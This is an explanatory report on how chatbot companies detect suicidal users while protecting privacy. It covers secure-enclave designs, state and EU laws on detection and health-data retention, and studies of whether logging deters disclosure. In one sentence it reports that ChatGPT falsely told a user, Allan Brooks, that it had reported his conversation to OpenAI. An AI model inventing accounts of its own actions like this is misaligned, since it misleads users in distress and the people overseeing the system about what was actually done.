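Dana's phone could store the chats and count how many messages per week show signs of suicidal thoughts. If the phone isn't powerful enough to run a good classifier, the company could run one on its own servers inside a secure enclave. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and produces a signed statement of which software is running there. Before sending anything, the phone would check that the statement matches a version of the software that independent experts had examined.

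*OpenPcc* (2026) presents an openly available design for running chatbots this way and shows that enclaves need not be slow. In tests, the design added less than 10% to the main computation for each request, not counting the overhead of the secure hardware itself. A system that used homomorphic encryption took about five seconds or more to produce each word.

Outsiders still have trouble verifying what software the large companies run. According to *OpenPcc*, Apple publishes the software on its private AI servers, but not everything someone would need to rebuild it. Google and Anthropic publish neither the finished software nor the source code for their designs. Apple also makes the chips used to verify its servers, so its users have to trust the company that the enclave is supposed to keep out.

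The *OpenPcc* design erases each request after answering it, but a system that looks for a build-up over weeks has to store something. An enclave could keep an encrypted weekly count for Dana and release nothing until the count rose sharply. Because the company could later change the software to release more, Dana's phone would have to reject any update that outsiders had not checked.

Someone would also have to receive the alert. The business systems send it to the customer, which here would be Dana, who already knows. It might still help if the chatbot pointed out that Dana's messages had become darker over the past month and offered to contact the sister. Otherwise, Dana would have to choose a recipient in advance, such as a friend, a therapist or a crisis service.

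False alarms would be harder to catch if no one read the conversation. A bank's staff can check a flag by reading the bank's own logs, and OpenAI's reviewers currently check flags for trusted contacts. Without that check, the sister would also be alerted when the classifier was wrong. As a reasonable compromise, the phone could ask Dana whether to show the exchange to a reviewer. But people in the most danger may refuse, and the designers would have to decide whether to send the alert anyway.

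Giving control to the customer can also leave the person who wrote the messages worse off. If Dana uses Claude through work, the customer is Dana's employer. Anthropic's new system looks for misuse such as cyberattacks, but the chats in the employer's storage would include anything Dana had written about suicide. Dana might prefer to have those messages read by a trained stranger at Anthropic than by a manager who could decide on Dana's promotion.

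### Why one conversation went wrong

Even a perfect version of these systems would leave some questions unanswered. Tamkin and colleagues say Clio finds only patterns that recur across many conversations, so it is not useful for spotting a single extreme case. Differential privacy is designed to hide such cases.

Suppose a noisy count shows about 1,500 suicidal users got no helpline number. Engineers know something has failed, but not whether the classifier missed the messages, the chatbot treated them as fiction or the link didn't load. They can test each explanation with scripted conversations. If none of the scripts reproduces the fault, they will probably need to see a real chat in which it happened.

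Some failures don't fit any category the designers have thought of. When the psychologist Ursula Whiteside read Rottenberg's log, she noticed that ChatGPT had never explored why Rottenberg was hiding her suicidal thoughts from her therapist. Now that Whiteside has identified this problem, software could look for it in a million chats. Before that, a system like Clio might have described the conversation as emotional support and given no sign that anything was missing.

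Someone had to read Brooks's conversation to discover that ChatGPT had falsely claimed to have reported it to OpenAI. A company can now measure how often its chatbot invents such reports without anyone reading more chats.

People also have to check that the software is answering the question they meant to ask. The outside researchers in Anthropic's 2026 studies practised on WildChat, a public collection of chats that they could read. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories when Claude applied them to private conversations. Anthropic says such errors are hard to catch because no one can read the underlying text.

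Adam Raine's last photograph shows how much can depend on one item. His parents allege that it scored 0%, which would look the same in a statistical report as a holiday picture's score. Someone would have to look at the photograph to discover the mistake.

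## What health-data law and chatbot law require and forbid

The law partly determines whether a company still has a photograph like Raine's for someone to re-examine. In the United States, one group of laws requires chatbot companies to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and, in most cases, to publish how often they responded. Another group restricts the collection and storage of health data, which can include software's guess about someone's mental health. Washington State has passed one of each, and both can apply to the same message, but the newer law does not mention the older one.

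### Duties to detect and report

Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you*, counted 11 states with chatbot laws in June 2026. Hawaii has since become the twelfth, according to Inside Privacy's *State and Federal Developments in Minors' Privacy in 2026* (2026). More may follow, because legislators in 37 states introduced about 126 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a US data-privacy think tank.

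The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) allows a company to offer a companion chatbot only if it maintains a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content. The law has applied since January 1, 2026, as Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) notes. When a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the chatbot must refer them to a crisis service, such as a hotline. From July 1, 2027, the company must also send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report that gives the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year and describes the company's protocols. The report may not contain anything else, and the law specifically prohibits including personal information about users.

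An analysis for the California Assembly describes an earlier draft of the law that would have required companies to report how often suicidal thoughts came up, whether the user or the chatbot raised them, and to undergo regular outside audits. The final law has neither requirement. A count of referrals is easier to produce but much less informative, because it leaves out everyone whose distress the software missed and counts a person who gets ten referrals ten times.

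Three states passed similar laws in 2026: Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546*, Washington's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* and Connecticut's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (SB 5). Washington's and Connecticut's chatbot rules take effect on January 1, 2027, and so does Oregon's law, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

| Law | What the company must detect | Yearly count of referrals | Who can sue |
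| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 243 | Expressions of suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm | Yes, through a state office | Anyone a violation injures, for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| Oregon SB 1546 | Thoughts of suicide or self-harm, or intent | Yes, on a public website | Anyone a violation injures, for the same amounts |
| Washington HB 2225 | Suicidal thoughts or self-harm, including eating disorders | Yes, on the company's website and in its app | The attorney general, and individuals for actual damages |
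| Connecticut SB 5 | Expressions "clearly indicating" a risk of suicide, self-harm or imminent violence | No | The attorney general only |

All four laws apply to companion chatbots, and it is not clear that ChatGPT is one. California's definition probably covers it. That definition includes systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across many conversations. It exempts bots that people use only for customer service, productivity and similar tasks, but people also use ChatGPT for much else.

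Oregon's narrower definition covers only systems designed to simulate a sustained relationship, partly by retaining information from earlier sessions. A chatbot that retains nothing between sessions therefore seems to fall outside the law. Legislators may not have intended this, but a company could avoid Oregon's detection duty by removing its chatbot's memory.

The four laws neither require nor forbid companies to keep transcripts. A company can produce the yearly count by adding one to a running total whenever it shows someone a helpline number, without recording who the person was or what they wrote.

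Oregon and Connecticut require systems to retain a little information about earlier referrals. In Oregon, the protocol must provide "additional intervention" for someone who continues to express suicidal thoughts after a referral. Connecticut requires a further referral to mental health services, consistent with clinical best practice. A yes-or-no marker showing that the first referral happened would be enough. Neither law specifies how long to keep the marker, so it is unclear whether the duty extends to someone who comes back three weeks later.

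The threat of lawsuits may influence storage more than the reporting rules do. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) warns that because "violation" is undefined, claims could accumulate with each failure to comply. A company that missed 20 messages from one user in Oregon might then owe $20,000. Its lawyers would want evidence of what the software did. A dated entry showing that the helpline number appeared would answer some claims without preserving any text. But if the user alleged that the software had ignored a message, only the message itself would settle the claim.

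### HIPAA and the FTC

HIPAA usually doesn't apply to consumer chatbots because it covers particular organisations, not health information in general. It covers health plans, the clearing houses that process claims, and health care providers who bill electronically. It also covers "business associates", the contractors who handle patients' information for these organisations. OpenAI is none of these when it runs Dana's personal account. If Dana pasted a hospital letter into ChatGPT, HIPAA would still protect the hospital's copy but not OpenAI's.

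HIPAA can apply when a clinic or an insurer offers the chatbot. A hospital that hires an AI company to run an assistant for its patients must sign a contract binding the company to HIPAA's rules. Grow Therapy's coach probably also falls under HIPAA, because clients use it between sessions with licensed clinicians. The same statement about suicide could therefore have federal protection in one app but not in another.

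The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, fills part of the gap. In 2023 it ordered BetterHelp, an online counselling company, to pay $7.8 million. The FTC alleged that BetterHelp had promised to keep clients' health information private, then gave their email addresses and intake questionnaire answers to Facebook, Snapchat and other companies for advertising. In 2024 Cerebral, an online mental health provider, agreed to pay more than $7 million over similar allegations about the data of nearly 3.2 million people.

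Both orders restrict sharing for advertising and require a schedule for deleting data. Cerebral also had to delete most data it did not need for treatment, payment or health care operations, unless clients agreed to let it keep the data. Neither case was about staff reading conversations to check whether a service was safe. The orders bind only the two companies, so others can treat them as a warning but don't have to follow the same schedule.

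The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule applies to some health apps that HIPAA doesn't cover. If someone's health record gets out without their permission, the company must notify them and the FTC, whether it deliberately gave the record to an advertiser or a thief stole it. The rule covers electronic health records that can draw information from several sources and that exist mainly for the individual's own use. An ordinary chat history probably doesn't qualify, but a chatbot's records could easily qualify if it imported data from a user's hospital portal and sleep tracker. Even then, the rule would govern what the company did after a disclosure, not how long it kept the chats.

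### Washington's rules on inferred health data

The Washington State Legislature's *Washington My Health My Data Act* (2023) gives HIPAA's limited reach as a reason for the law. The Act covers personal information that identifies someone's past, present or future physical or mental health status, expressly including information that a company infers with an algorithm. The Washington State Attorney General's Office's *Protecting Washingtonians' Personal Health Data and Privacy* (2025) gives the example of a shop that calculated a "pregnancy prediction score" from customers' purchases. A classifier's self-harm score, calculated from someone's messages, is the same sort of inference.

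Under the Act, "collecting" health data includes inferring it and retaining it. A company may collect it only with the person's consent for a stated purpose, or as far as needed to provide something the person has requested. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent.

Dana asked for a chat but not for a score. OpenAI could reply that, from January 2027, the score is a necessary part of the chat, because HB 2225 prohibits companies from offering a companion chatbot in Washington without a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts. This is a good argument for scoring each message as it arrives, but a poor one for keeping the score for years, which HB 2225 does not require.

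The Act also lets employees see the data only if they need it for the purpose the person agreed to, or to provide the product the person requested. Review for a trusted-contact alert fits this rule well, since the user chose the feature. Having staff read a random sample of chats to look for faults is harder to justify. The company would probably need separate consent for that, and the people it most wanted to learn from might refuse.

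### A deletion request from Spokane

Suppose Dana lives in Spokane, Washington, instead of Ohio, and writes the message about suicide on the night of March 1, 2027. Software flags it, ChatGPT shows the 988 number, a reviewer reads the exchange and Dana's sister gets an alert. The next day, Dana asks OpenAI to delete everything it holds about Dana's mental health.

OpenAI has 45 days, until April 16, to comply with Dana's deletion request. If it reasonably needs longer, it can extend the period once, to May 31, but it must explain the delay to Dana before the first deadline. It can take up to six months to delete backup copies, starting from the day it confirms that the request came from Dana. A patient has no equivalent right against a hospital because HIPAA does not include a right to deletion, as Quarles' *Diving into the Washington My Health My Data Act* points out.

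OpenAI has to delete the transcript, along with any score, safety summary or reviewer's decision that it can link to Dana and that reveals the crisis. Its usual 30-day deletion period would meet the deadline for the transcript. The company publishes no period for scores or decisions, so Dana would have to ask for their deletion specifically, and the request might not reach the right system. If Dana had written to Claude, Anthropic would also have to delete its safety scores, despite its published retention period of up to seven years, unless an exemption applied.

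OpenAI must also tell its contractors and any other company that received the data to delete it. The commentary *Washington My Health My Data Act* warns that if someone moves their health data from one service to another and then asks the first to delete it, the second may have "no option" but to delete it too. Read strictly, the rule might even require OpenAI to ask Dana's sister to delete the alert, because the Act defines a third party as an "entity" without making clear whether a relative is one.

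OpenAI can keep some records. The yearly number of referrals contains nothing about Dana, and HB 2225 requires OpenAI to publish it. The Act also does not cover de-identified data, but to meet its definition, OpenAI would have to make sure that nobody could reasonably link the data to Dana, promise publicly not to try, and bind anyone who received the data to the same terms. A transcript that left out Dana's name but included the sister's job and the family history would probably not meet that definition.

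The Act also exempts data that researchers use for public-interest or peer-reviewed studies under an independent ethics board, as long as the board is satisfied with the privacy safeguards. Another exemption covers the "patient safety work product" that hospitals create when they investigate their own errors. If legislators extended that scheme to chatbot companies, a company could keep an analysis of what went wrong in Dana's conversation after deleting the conversation.

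Companies may keep health data to deal with security incidents, fraud, harassment, malicious conduct or illegal activity, but they must prove that this exemption applies. If Dana had threatened to kill someone, OpenAI could have kept the threat for an investigation. Having suicidal thoughts is not a crime, so a company can't easily use this exemption to keep a disclosure of distress. A company that puts cyberattacks, threats and suicidal messages into one store of "flagged chats" may have a legal right to keep only part of it.

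A log of which employee opened Dana's chat is harder to classify. It protects Dana, but an entry that gives "self-harm" as the reason also reveals the crisis. A company that sells health data faces a similar problem, because it must keep a signed copy of the customer's authorisation for six years, even if the customer asks it to delete the data. The attorney general's office suggests blacking out the health information and keeping the rest of the form. OpenAI might likewise remove the reason from the log and keep the time and the employee's name, though the guidance does not address this case.

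The Act has no exemption for legal holds or for records that a company wants for its own defence. A company facing a federal court's preservation order would almost certainly obey it. Without such an order, the company might have to delete the best evidence that it had complied with HB 2225. The Act also does not specify what happens to a model already trained on the chat.

Dana could sue if OpenAI ignored the request. A company that breaks either Washington law also breaks the state's Consumer Protection Act, and an article on LexBlog notes that legislators modelled the right to sue under HB 2225 on the one in the earlier Act. A court can triple the damages and award legal fees. But a private plaintiff must show an injury to "business or property", and distress alone does not qualify, so someone whose private conversation was kept too long may have no qualifying injury. The attorney general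 can act without showing such an injury.

### Utah and Vermont

A 2025 Utah law covers mental health chatbots, meaning those that a company presents as able to provide therapy or treat mental health conditions, or that a reasonable person would believe can do so. The company may not sell or share a user's identifiable health information, or anything the user types, except in a few situations, such as when a health care provider requests it and the user consents. The law also restricts advertising based on what users type. It doesn't limit how long the company can keep conversations or prevent its staff from reading them.

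Utah's law gives a company some legal protection if it writes a safety policy, files it with the state and follows it. The policy must cover regular reviews of the chatbot's safety and ways of responding when a user is in acute danger. The law therefore gives the company a reason to examine conversations itself, while restricting outsiders' access to them. It is unclear whether the law covers ChatGPT, because OpenAI does not present it as a therapist, even if some users believe it is one.

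The first version of the Vermont General Assembly's *H.814* (2026) contained similar rules. It would have barred companies from selling mental health chatbot users' data. It would also have let people withdraw consent and make the company destroy their recordings within 10 days. This second rule covered only neural data (measurements of the nervous system) from devices that people control with brain activity alone.

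The text that the Vermont General Assembly passed contains neither rule. It recognises a right to "mental and neural data privacy" and orders a report by January 15, 2027, on what further legislation Vermont needs. Vermont also enacted *No. 156* (2026), which began as a separate bill, H.816. According to PPC Land's *Vermont bans AI-only therapy and tightens data broker rules*, this law allows only mental health professionals to provide the mental health services that a company offers to the public. No. 156 does little to settle what OpenAI may do with Dana's message.

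### Europe

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits organisations from processing data about someone's health unless one of ten exceptions applies. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the categories of data that Article 9 protects broadly enough to include facts that an organisation could infer from other data. A self-harm score and the message it is based on are therefore very likely to count as health data.

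Explicit consent is the most straightforward exception. A company would have to ask for it separately and let users withdraw it as easily as they gave it. Another exception allows processing to protect someone's life, but only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting. This exception fits an unconscious patient better than someone able to write to a chatbot, and it can hardly justify scanning every user's messages.

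A third possibility is health care, provided that a professional with a duty of secrecy is responsible for the data. A company that employed clinicians as reviewers would come closer to meeting this condition, but it would still have to show that it was providing care. The remaining possibility is "substantial public interest", which needs a basis in EU or national law. Britain, which kept most of the GDPR after leaving the EU, has such a provision for safeguarding. It lets an organisation process health data without consent to protect a child or an adult at risk, for example where asking for consent would undermine the protection. The provision might cover a British user in crisis, but it was not written for the routine storage of millions of chats.

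Europeans can demand that a company erase their personal data, and the company must usually do so within a month. It can refuse to erase data it needs to meet a legal obligation or defend a legal claim. Washington's Act has no equivalent exceptions, so OpenAI could more easily keep proof that it referred a user to a helpline if the user was in Europe than if they were in Washington.

Users can also demand a copy of their data, a right researchers have used to collect donated chat histories. This right probably covers a reviewer's notes, because the Court of Justice held in 2017 that an examiner's comments on an exam paper are the candidate's personal data. In a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, the court ruled that customers can find out when and why staff looked at their data, but usually not which employees did. A European in Dana's position could therefore ask OpenAI whether and when anyone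 opened the chat, even though OpenAI does not offer users an access log.

The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess students. The logs must record events that help identify risks, though not necessarily full transcripts, and companies must keep them for at least six months. General chatbots are not on the high-risk list. A system that inferred distress from the sound of a user's voice might be, because the list includes emotion recognition. Inferring it from typed words would not count as emotion recognition, because the Act's definition requires biometric data. Software that ranks emergency calls is also high-risk, so a chatbot company that began dispatching ambulances could be covered.

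These duties have not started yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Another part of the AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents, which can include a death to which the model contributed. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Act's voluntary code of practice, under which companies are to keep their documentation of such an incident for at least five years. A company can do this only if it learns of the death before deleting the relevant chats, and after a suicide the family may need months to find out that a chatbot was involved.

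### How far detection and privacy conflict

Hanson argues in *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, written for FPF, that the two groups of laws are heading for conflict. Hanson writes that companies must analyse conversations heavily and retain sensitive health data to detect suicide risk effectively. But Washington and Connecticut restrict what companies can do with inferences about a person's mental state.

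Hanson's position on retention goes further than the statutes, because a company can meet the basic duty to detect and refer in all four states without storing any text. Hanson's position on inference has stronger support, because Washington law counts even a score that exists for a second as "collected" by the company.

The stronger case for storing conversations is the quality of detection that the laws require. California, Oregon and Connecticut require "evidence-based methods", while Washington requires only "reasonable" ones. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* notes that Connecticut's law does not define "evidence-based methods". California's and Oregon's laws do not define the phrase either. Hanson knows of no scalable, highly accurate or universally validated way to predict suicide outside strict clinical settings.

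Software recognizes explicit statements of distress reasonably well, but vague ones much less reliably. In one test that Hanson describes, a user wrote, "I wonder about death lately, but not how or when it would happen." The chatbot treated this as a philosophical remark and offered no crisis resources. To show that a new classifier catches such sentences, a company needs examples from people who were really at risk, and preferably some idea of what happened to them. Removing identifying details from these examples may also remove the context that makes a vague sentence alarming, but keeping that context makes it easier to work out who wrote it.

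Training data will also underrepresent the users it is most important for the software to recognise if people who talk to chatbots about their mental health refuse consent or later withdraw it. Hanson cites Vermont's H.814 as requiring revocable consent, but the enacted text does not require it. Washington's Act does let people withdraw consent, so the concern applies there. Legislators may reasonably accept this drawback, because a right to refuse would mean little if companies could ignore it whenever the data was useful.

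Hanson wants policymakers to clarify safe harbours, which protect a company from liability if it takes certain steps, and to consider having human reviewers evaluate cases that the software may miss. The article doesn't include a draft safe harbour. Utah's protection for companies that file and follow a safety policy is a partial model, but it applies to the chatbot's conduct and would not excuse a company that kept health data unlawfully.

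The simplest safe harbour would state that scoring a message and immediately discarding the score does not count as collecting health data. Companies could then detect distress without first asking someone in crisis to consent, and few privacy advocates would have much reason to object. A second, more controversial rule could let companies keep a score or referral marker, without any text, for perhaps three months after a deletion request, and use it only to detect a worsening crisis. This would help with someone like Adam Raine, whose flagged messages allegedly rose over four months. But if Dana asked OpenAI to delete the conversation, OpenAI could lawfully keep the score or marker.

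Human review would be the hardest practice to fit into a safe harbour. To find the distress that software misses, reviewers have to read chats it did not flag, and most of those come from people who are not in danger and have no reason to expect anyone to read them. A safe harbour covering all such chats would remove much of the protection that Washington's Act now gives. Legislators could instead limit the safe harbour to a small, quickly deleted sample and require clear notice to users.

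## Whether people disclose less when they know they are logged

People who are clearly told that a stranger may read their chats may write less in them. Roughly 1.35 million people a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in ChatGPT. If a notice led even 1% of them to stop telling the chatbot, that would be about 13,500 people, and they might not tell anyone else.

The most relevant studies are recent and small. Some older studies are larger, but they involved doctors, army questionnaires and animated interviewers rather than the chatbots people use today.

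### What users think happens to their chats

For *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 US adults who used a general-purpose chatbot for mental health support at least once a month. They left the word "privacy" out of their recruitment material to avoid attracting mainly people who already worried about it.

Seven of the 21 people thought that health privacy rules such as HIPAA covered their chats. One wrongly reasoned that a chatbot with a database of research must also know and follow the law. Another remembered signing confidentiality papers with therapists and wrongly assumed that ChatGPT's terms contained something similar. Seventeen had only a vague idea of how companies store or use their chats, and 13 said they never read privacy policies.

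Even people who take precautions can misjudge how much those precautions protect them. One ChatGPT user had opted out of letting OpenAI train on her messages. Kwesi and colleagues describe this as disabling message retention, but opting out of training does not make OpenAI delete a saved chat.

Ten participants withheld or disguised details. One left out names and exact dates. A woman in her sixties or seventies asked the chatbot to tell a story about "a 65-year-old woman in a book" and then discussed her own troubles as if they were the character's. These participants said such measures made them far more comfortable talking about their feelings. So fear of logging may make people harder to understand more than it silences them. A safety classifier should normally ignore a conversation about a character in a book, and a reviewer who opened one might take it for fiction.

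The other 11 took no precautions. Five of them thought it was pointless to try, and seven saw possible harm but cared more about feeling better right away.

The interviews can't show how many people have stopped confiding in chatbots because of logging, since only people still using a chatbot qualified, which excluded anyone who had quit out of fear. Participants also described their own behaviour, and the researchers had no chat logs to check their accounts against.

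Some people switch to another company's AI rather than disclose less. A participant in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) used Claude almost exclusively for mental health because of ChatGPT's reputation and what the participant saw as Anthropic's better privacy protections. It is less clear than it seems that this choice is safe, because Anthropic retains flagged chats for long periods. Switching also makes changes in disclosure harder to measure. If OpenAI published a blunt notice about logging and disclosures on ChatGPT fell, some of the drop might come from people who now confide in Claude.

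### Notices and promises to forget

A few researchers have changed what a chatbot tells people about privacy and observed how they responded. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) gave ten computer science students a copy of ChatGPT and everyday tasks such as drafting emails and summarising text. In a second session, one to four days later, a warning panel appeared whenever a student tried to send a message containing names, addresses or similar details. The panel offered to remove, replace or generalise them.

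*Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) compares how students used a chatbot with and without a privacy panel. Students without the panel concentrated on the task and showed little concern for privacy, but they protected more information when they had it, sometimes by editing the text themselves. Seven participants said that using the panel had made them think more about privacy and become more cautious about what they sent to chatbots.

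These results make it plausible that a notice changes behaviour, at least for a while. But every student in the first study used the panel in the second session, so practice could explain part of the difference. The students were also handling details that the researchers had supplied, so they lost nothing by deleting an invented phone number from an email. Someone who deletes the sentence about wanting to die is leaving out their reason for writing.

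Gautam (2025), in *Do Privacy Policies Matter?*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, had half the participants hear a summary of a privacy policy before using a voice-based mental health chatbot. Those who heard it rated their willingness to answer personal questions at 3.62 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.48 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gautam had calculated that the experiment needed 204 people but recruited only 26, all from personal contacts. Participants also only rated their willingness and didn't disclose anything. For both reasons, the thesis can't rule out an effect large enough to matter.

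*The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025) reports the most informative of the chatbot experiments. In it, 127 Americans talked to a chatbot on two days, once about loneliness and relationships and once about hobbies. The chatbot introduced itself to 63 of them as a friendly stranger that would not remember the conversation, and to the other 64 as a companion that would remember everything and get to know them.

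People felt more comfortable discussing loneliness with the stranger than with the companion, by just under half a point on a seven-point scale. The difference was about three quarters of a point among those who discussed loneliness on the first day. It disappeared among those who had talked about hobbies first, and they enjoyed the companion more. One participant who spoke to the companion kept some answers vague.

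Comfort did not clearly lead to more disclosure. Participants rated their own honesty at about 6.5 out of 7 with either chatbot, which left little room for improvement. On the emotional questions, they wrote an average of 86 words to the stranger and 73 to the companion. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with the companion receiving anywhere from 30 fewer words to three more. The experiment was probably too small to show whether people disclosed more to one chatbot than the other.

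The stranger also promised not to judge, and it hid the earlier conversation, which the companion displayed. Either difference could have put people at ease, even if they never thought about how long their messages would be kept. The stranger's promise about retention wasn't quite true, because the researchers logged every message, although they did not read them. A company running a similar test on suicidal users could not defend such a false promise.

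The promises in a notice may matter more than the presence of one. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) showed 300 US ChatGPT users 30 short scenarios each in which someone shared their chats. People found the sharing more acceptable if they had consented beforehand or if someone had anonymised the chats or removed personal details. The recipient (a hospital or a technology company) and the purpose (advertising or assessing mental health) made no detectable difference. If people react the same way to real logging, asking for their consent first will reassure them more than telling them "we keep this to make the system safer".

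### Teenagers and their doctors

Medical researchers have tested promises of confidentiality with larger groups. *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (Ford et al., 1997) describes a randomized experiment with 562 students at three Californian high schools. Each student listened to one of three versions of a recorded doctor's appointment, in which the doctor promised complete confidentiality, promised it with exceptions, or did not mention it.

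Among students who heard no promise of confidentiality, 39% said they would be willing to disclose sensitive information about sexuality, drug use or mental health, compared with 46.5% of those who heard a promise, with or without exceptions. The effect on seeking care was larger. 53% would return to a doctor who said nothing about confidentiality, 62% to one who promised it with exceptions and 72% to one who promised it completely. Mentioning the exceptions therefore lowered the share who would return by about ten percentage points. The qualified promise still did better than no promise, but each group had fewer than 200 students, so that nine-point difference could be due to chance.

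Whether an honest notice would also make chatbot users more open depends on what they believed beforehand. Many teenagers fear that a doctor will tell their parents, so even a partial promise of confidentiality reassures them. A chatbot user who wrongly believes that HIPAA applies would learn from an honest notice that they have less protection than they thought. For that person, the notice could have the same effect as moving from complete to qualified confidentiality, or a worse one.

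The students were also reacting to an imaginary appointment, so what they said they would do is weaker evidence than what they would have told a real doctor.

### Soldiers who had to give their names

Soldiers' answers to questions about their mental health can affect their careers. A 2008 US Army study, cited in *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* (Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues, 2017), compared a brigade's answers on the routine screening after deployment, which goes into each soldier's record, with 1,712 anonymous surveys from the same brigade. Depression, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and suicidal thoughts were two to four times as common on the anonymous surveys. A fifth of the soldiers whose anonymous answers suggested depression or PTSD said they were uncomfortable answering the routine screening honestly.

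Interest in receiving care was also two to four times as high on the anonymous survey. Many of these soldiers apparently wanted help but did not want the army to have a record of the request.

The comparison was not randomised, and nearly a third of the soldiers invited to take the anonymous survey did not take it. In *Does anonymity increase the reporting of mental health symptoms?*, Fear, Seddon and colleagues (2012) ran a better-controlled test with 611 British personnel in Iraq, handing out two versions of a questionnaire alternately. One asked for a name, date of birth, service number and address, and the other asked for no identifying details. The researchers promised everyone that commanders would not see individual answers.

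Probable PTSD appeared in 4.8% of the anonymous questionnaires and 1.7% of the named ones. For more common problems such as anxiety and depression, the figures were 22.9% and 18.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The PTSD result depends on only 20 people, 15 in one group and five in the other. Still, it suggests that promising confidentiality to people who give their names doesn't fully replace anonymity.

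A ChatGPT account also has an email address attached, so the British test is relevant. The American figures are a poor guide to the size of the effect for most users, because the army reads its screening forms and decides whom to promote, whereas a reviewer at OpenAI normally has no power over the user's job. The figures apply better to someone who thinks an employer might eventually get the chat.

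### A machine, with or without someone watching

People may tell a computer more because they think no person is involved. Gratch, Lucas and colleagues (2014) tested this in *It's Only a Computer* with an animated interviewer. They told some participants that software controlled it, and others that a person in another room was watching and controlling it. Those who believed it was software reported being less reluctant to disclose and trying less hard to make a good impression. Whether a person was really in control didn't affect either measure.

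A related paper by the same group measured what people revealed as well as how they felt. According to Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?*, people disclosed more openly when they thought they were speaking only to the computer. USC Today quotes a participant as saying of the other people present, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

In the first paper, Gratch and colleagues recruited 239 people but analysed only 154, partly because they dropped anyone who was mistaken about who was in control. This weakens the result, because dropping people after random assignment can leave two groups that differ in other ways. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes a different experiment that points in the opposite direction, with a modest increase in disclosure when researchers presented a chatbot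 as a person. Disclosure may depend on warmth as well as on the absence of an audience.

A safety log differs from a person in the next room because nobody reads it until later, if at all. Gratch and colleagues mention an older survey method in which respondents write an answer on a separate sheet and seal it in an envelope. People answer more honestly this way than when they tell the interviewer directly, even though they know someone will eventually read the sheet.

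Lucas and colleagues found something similar with soldiers. They asked members of the Colorado National Guard, just back from a year in Afghanistan, about three symptoms of PTSD. The soldiers reported more symptoms to an animated interviewer than on either their official screening or an anonymous computer form. This analysis included only 24 people, all of whom met the interviewer after filling in the anonymous form. The result from a larger second group only approached statistical significance.

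The experiment is useful because the researchers recorded it on video. They told the soldiers that nobody was watching live and that nobody outside the research team would see the recording. So some people will accept being recorded if they know who can see the recording. OpenAI and Anthropic would find it harder to make such a promise, since a court can order them to hand over a chat.

### Searching and reading after 2013

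In June 2013, newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's revelations about surveillance by the US National Security Agency. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney later found that traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects had fallen after the news. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found that Google searches had also fallen for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the government.

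These studies are valuable because they measured what large numbers of people did in ordinary life, without asking them anything. They are also the furthest from Dana's situation, because curiosity about terrorism is easier to give up than a need to talk, and people feared a government rather than a company's safety team. Both studies compare behaviour before and after a single event, so other changes at the time could explain part of the decline.

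The comparison with search could also understate the problem. As *A Conditional Companion* (2026) points out, a search engine must infer much about its users, while people who use a chatbot for their mental health describe their struggles to the company directly. They have more to lose if someone else reads what they wrote.

### People who keep talking anyway

Tran and colleagues provide some of the best evidence against a large chilling effect. Of the 300 ChatGPT users in their study, 82% called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, and on average they doubted that the chats would remain private. Yet 47% discussed health and wellness with ChatGPT and 35% discussed personal finances.

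Bad publicity hasn't stopped ChatGPT's growth either. Tran and colleagues put its weekly users at over 400 million in 2025, and the number had roughly doubled by February 2026, despite the court order that made OpenAI keep deleted chats. They also cite an analysis of 2.5 million Reddit posts in which concern about privacy rose after reports of security incidents, but people who post about their concerns may still keep using the service.

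This evidence shows that users have not generally stopped disclosing, and privacy advocates who predict that they will are probably wrong. But it is a poor test for a smaller effect. Someone who asks ChatGPT about back pain but never mentions suicide would appear undeterred in both Tran's survey and the total number of users. Many users may also not have heard about the court order. And people who keep disclosing may do so because they have no alternative. About half of the people Kwesi and colleagues interviewed couldn't afford professional help or couldn't get it for other reasons. One interviewee doubted that users would protect themselves, because "someone in crisis isn't going to stop and think to enable a VPN".

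Some people want a company to read what they wrote. Allan Brooks demanded that ChatGPT report his conversation to OpenAI. Five of the people Kwesi and colleagues interviewed hoped that sharing their struggles might help others, and one liked the idea of AI training on hers. Dana also asked for a kind of attention by naming a sister as a trusted contact. Such people might be disappointed to hear that nobody will see their messages. But wanting a sister to know is different from wanting a reviewer to know, and the soldiers' answers suggest that people can want help while fearing a record of it. A company can find out which kind of attention someone wants only by asking.

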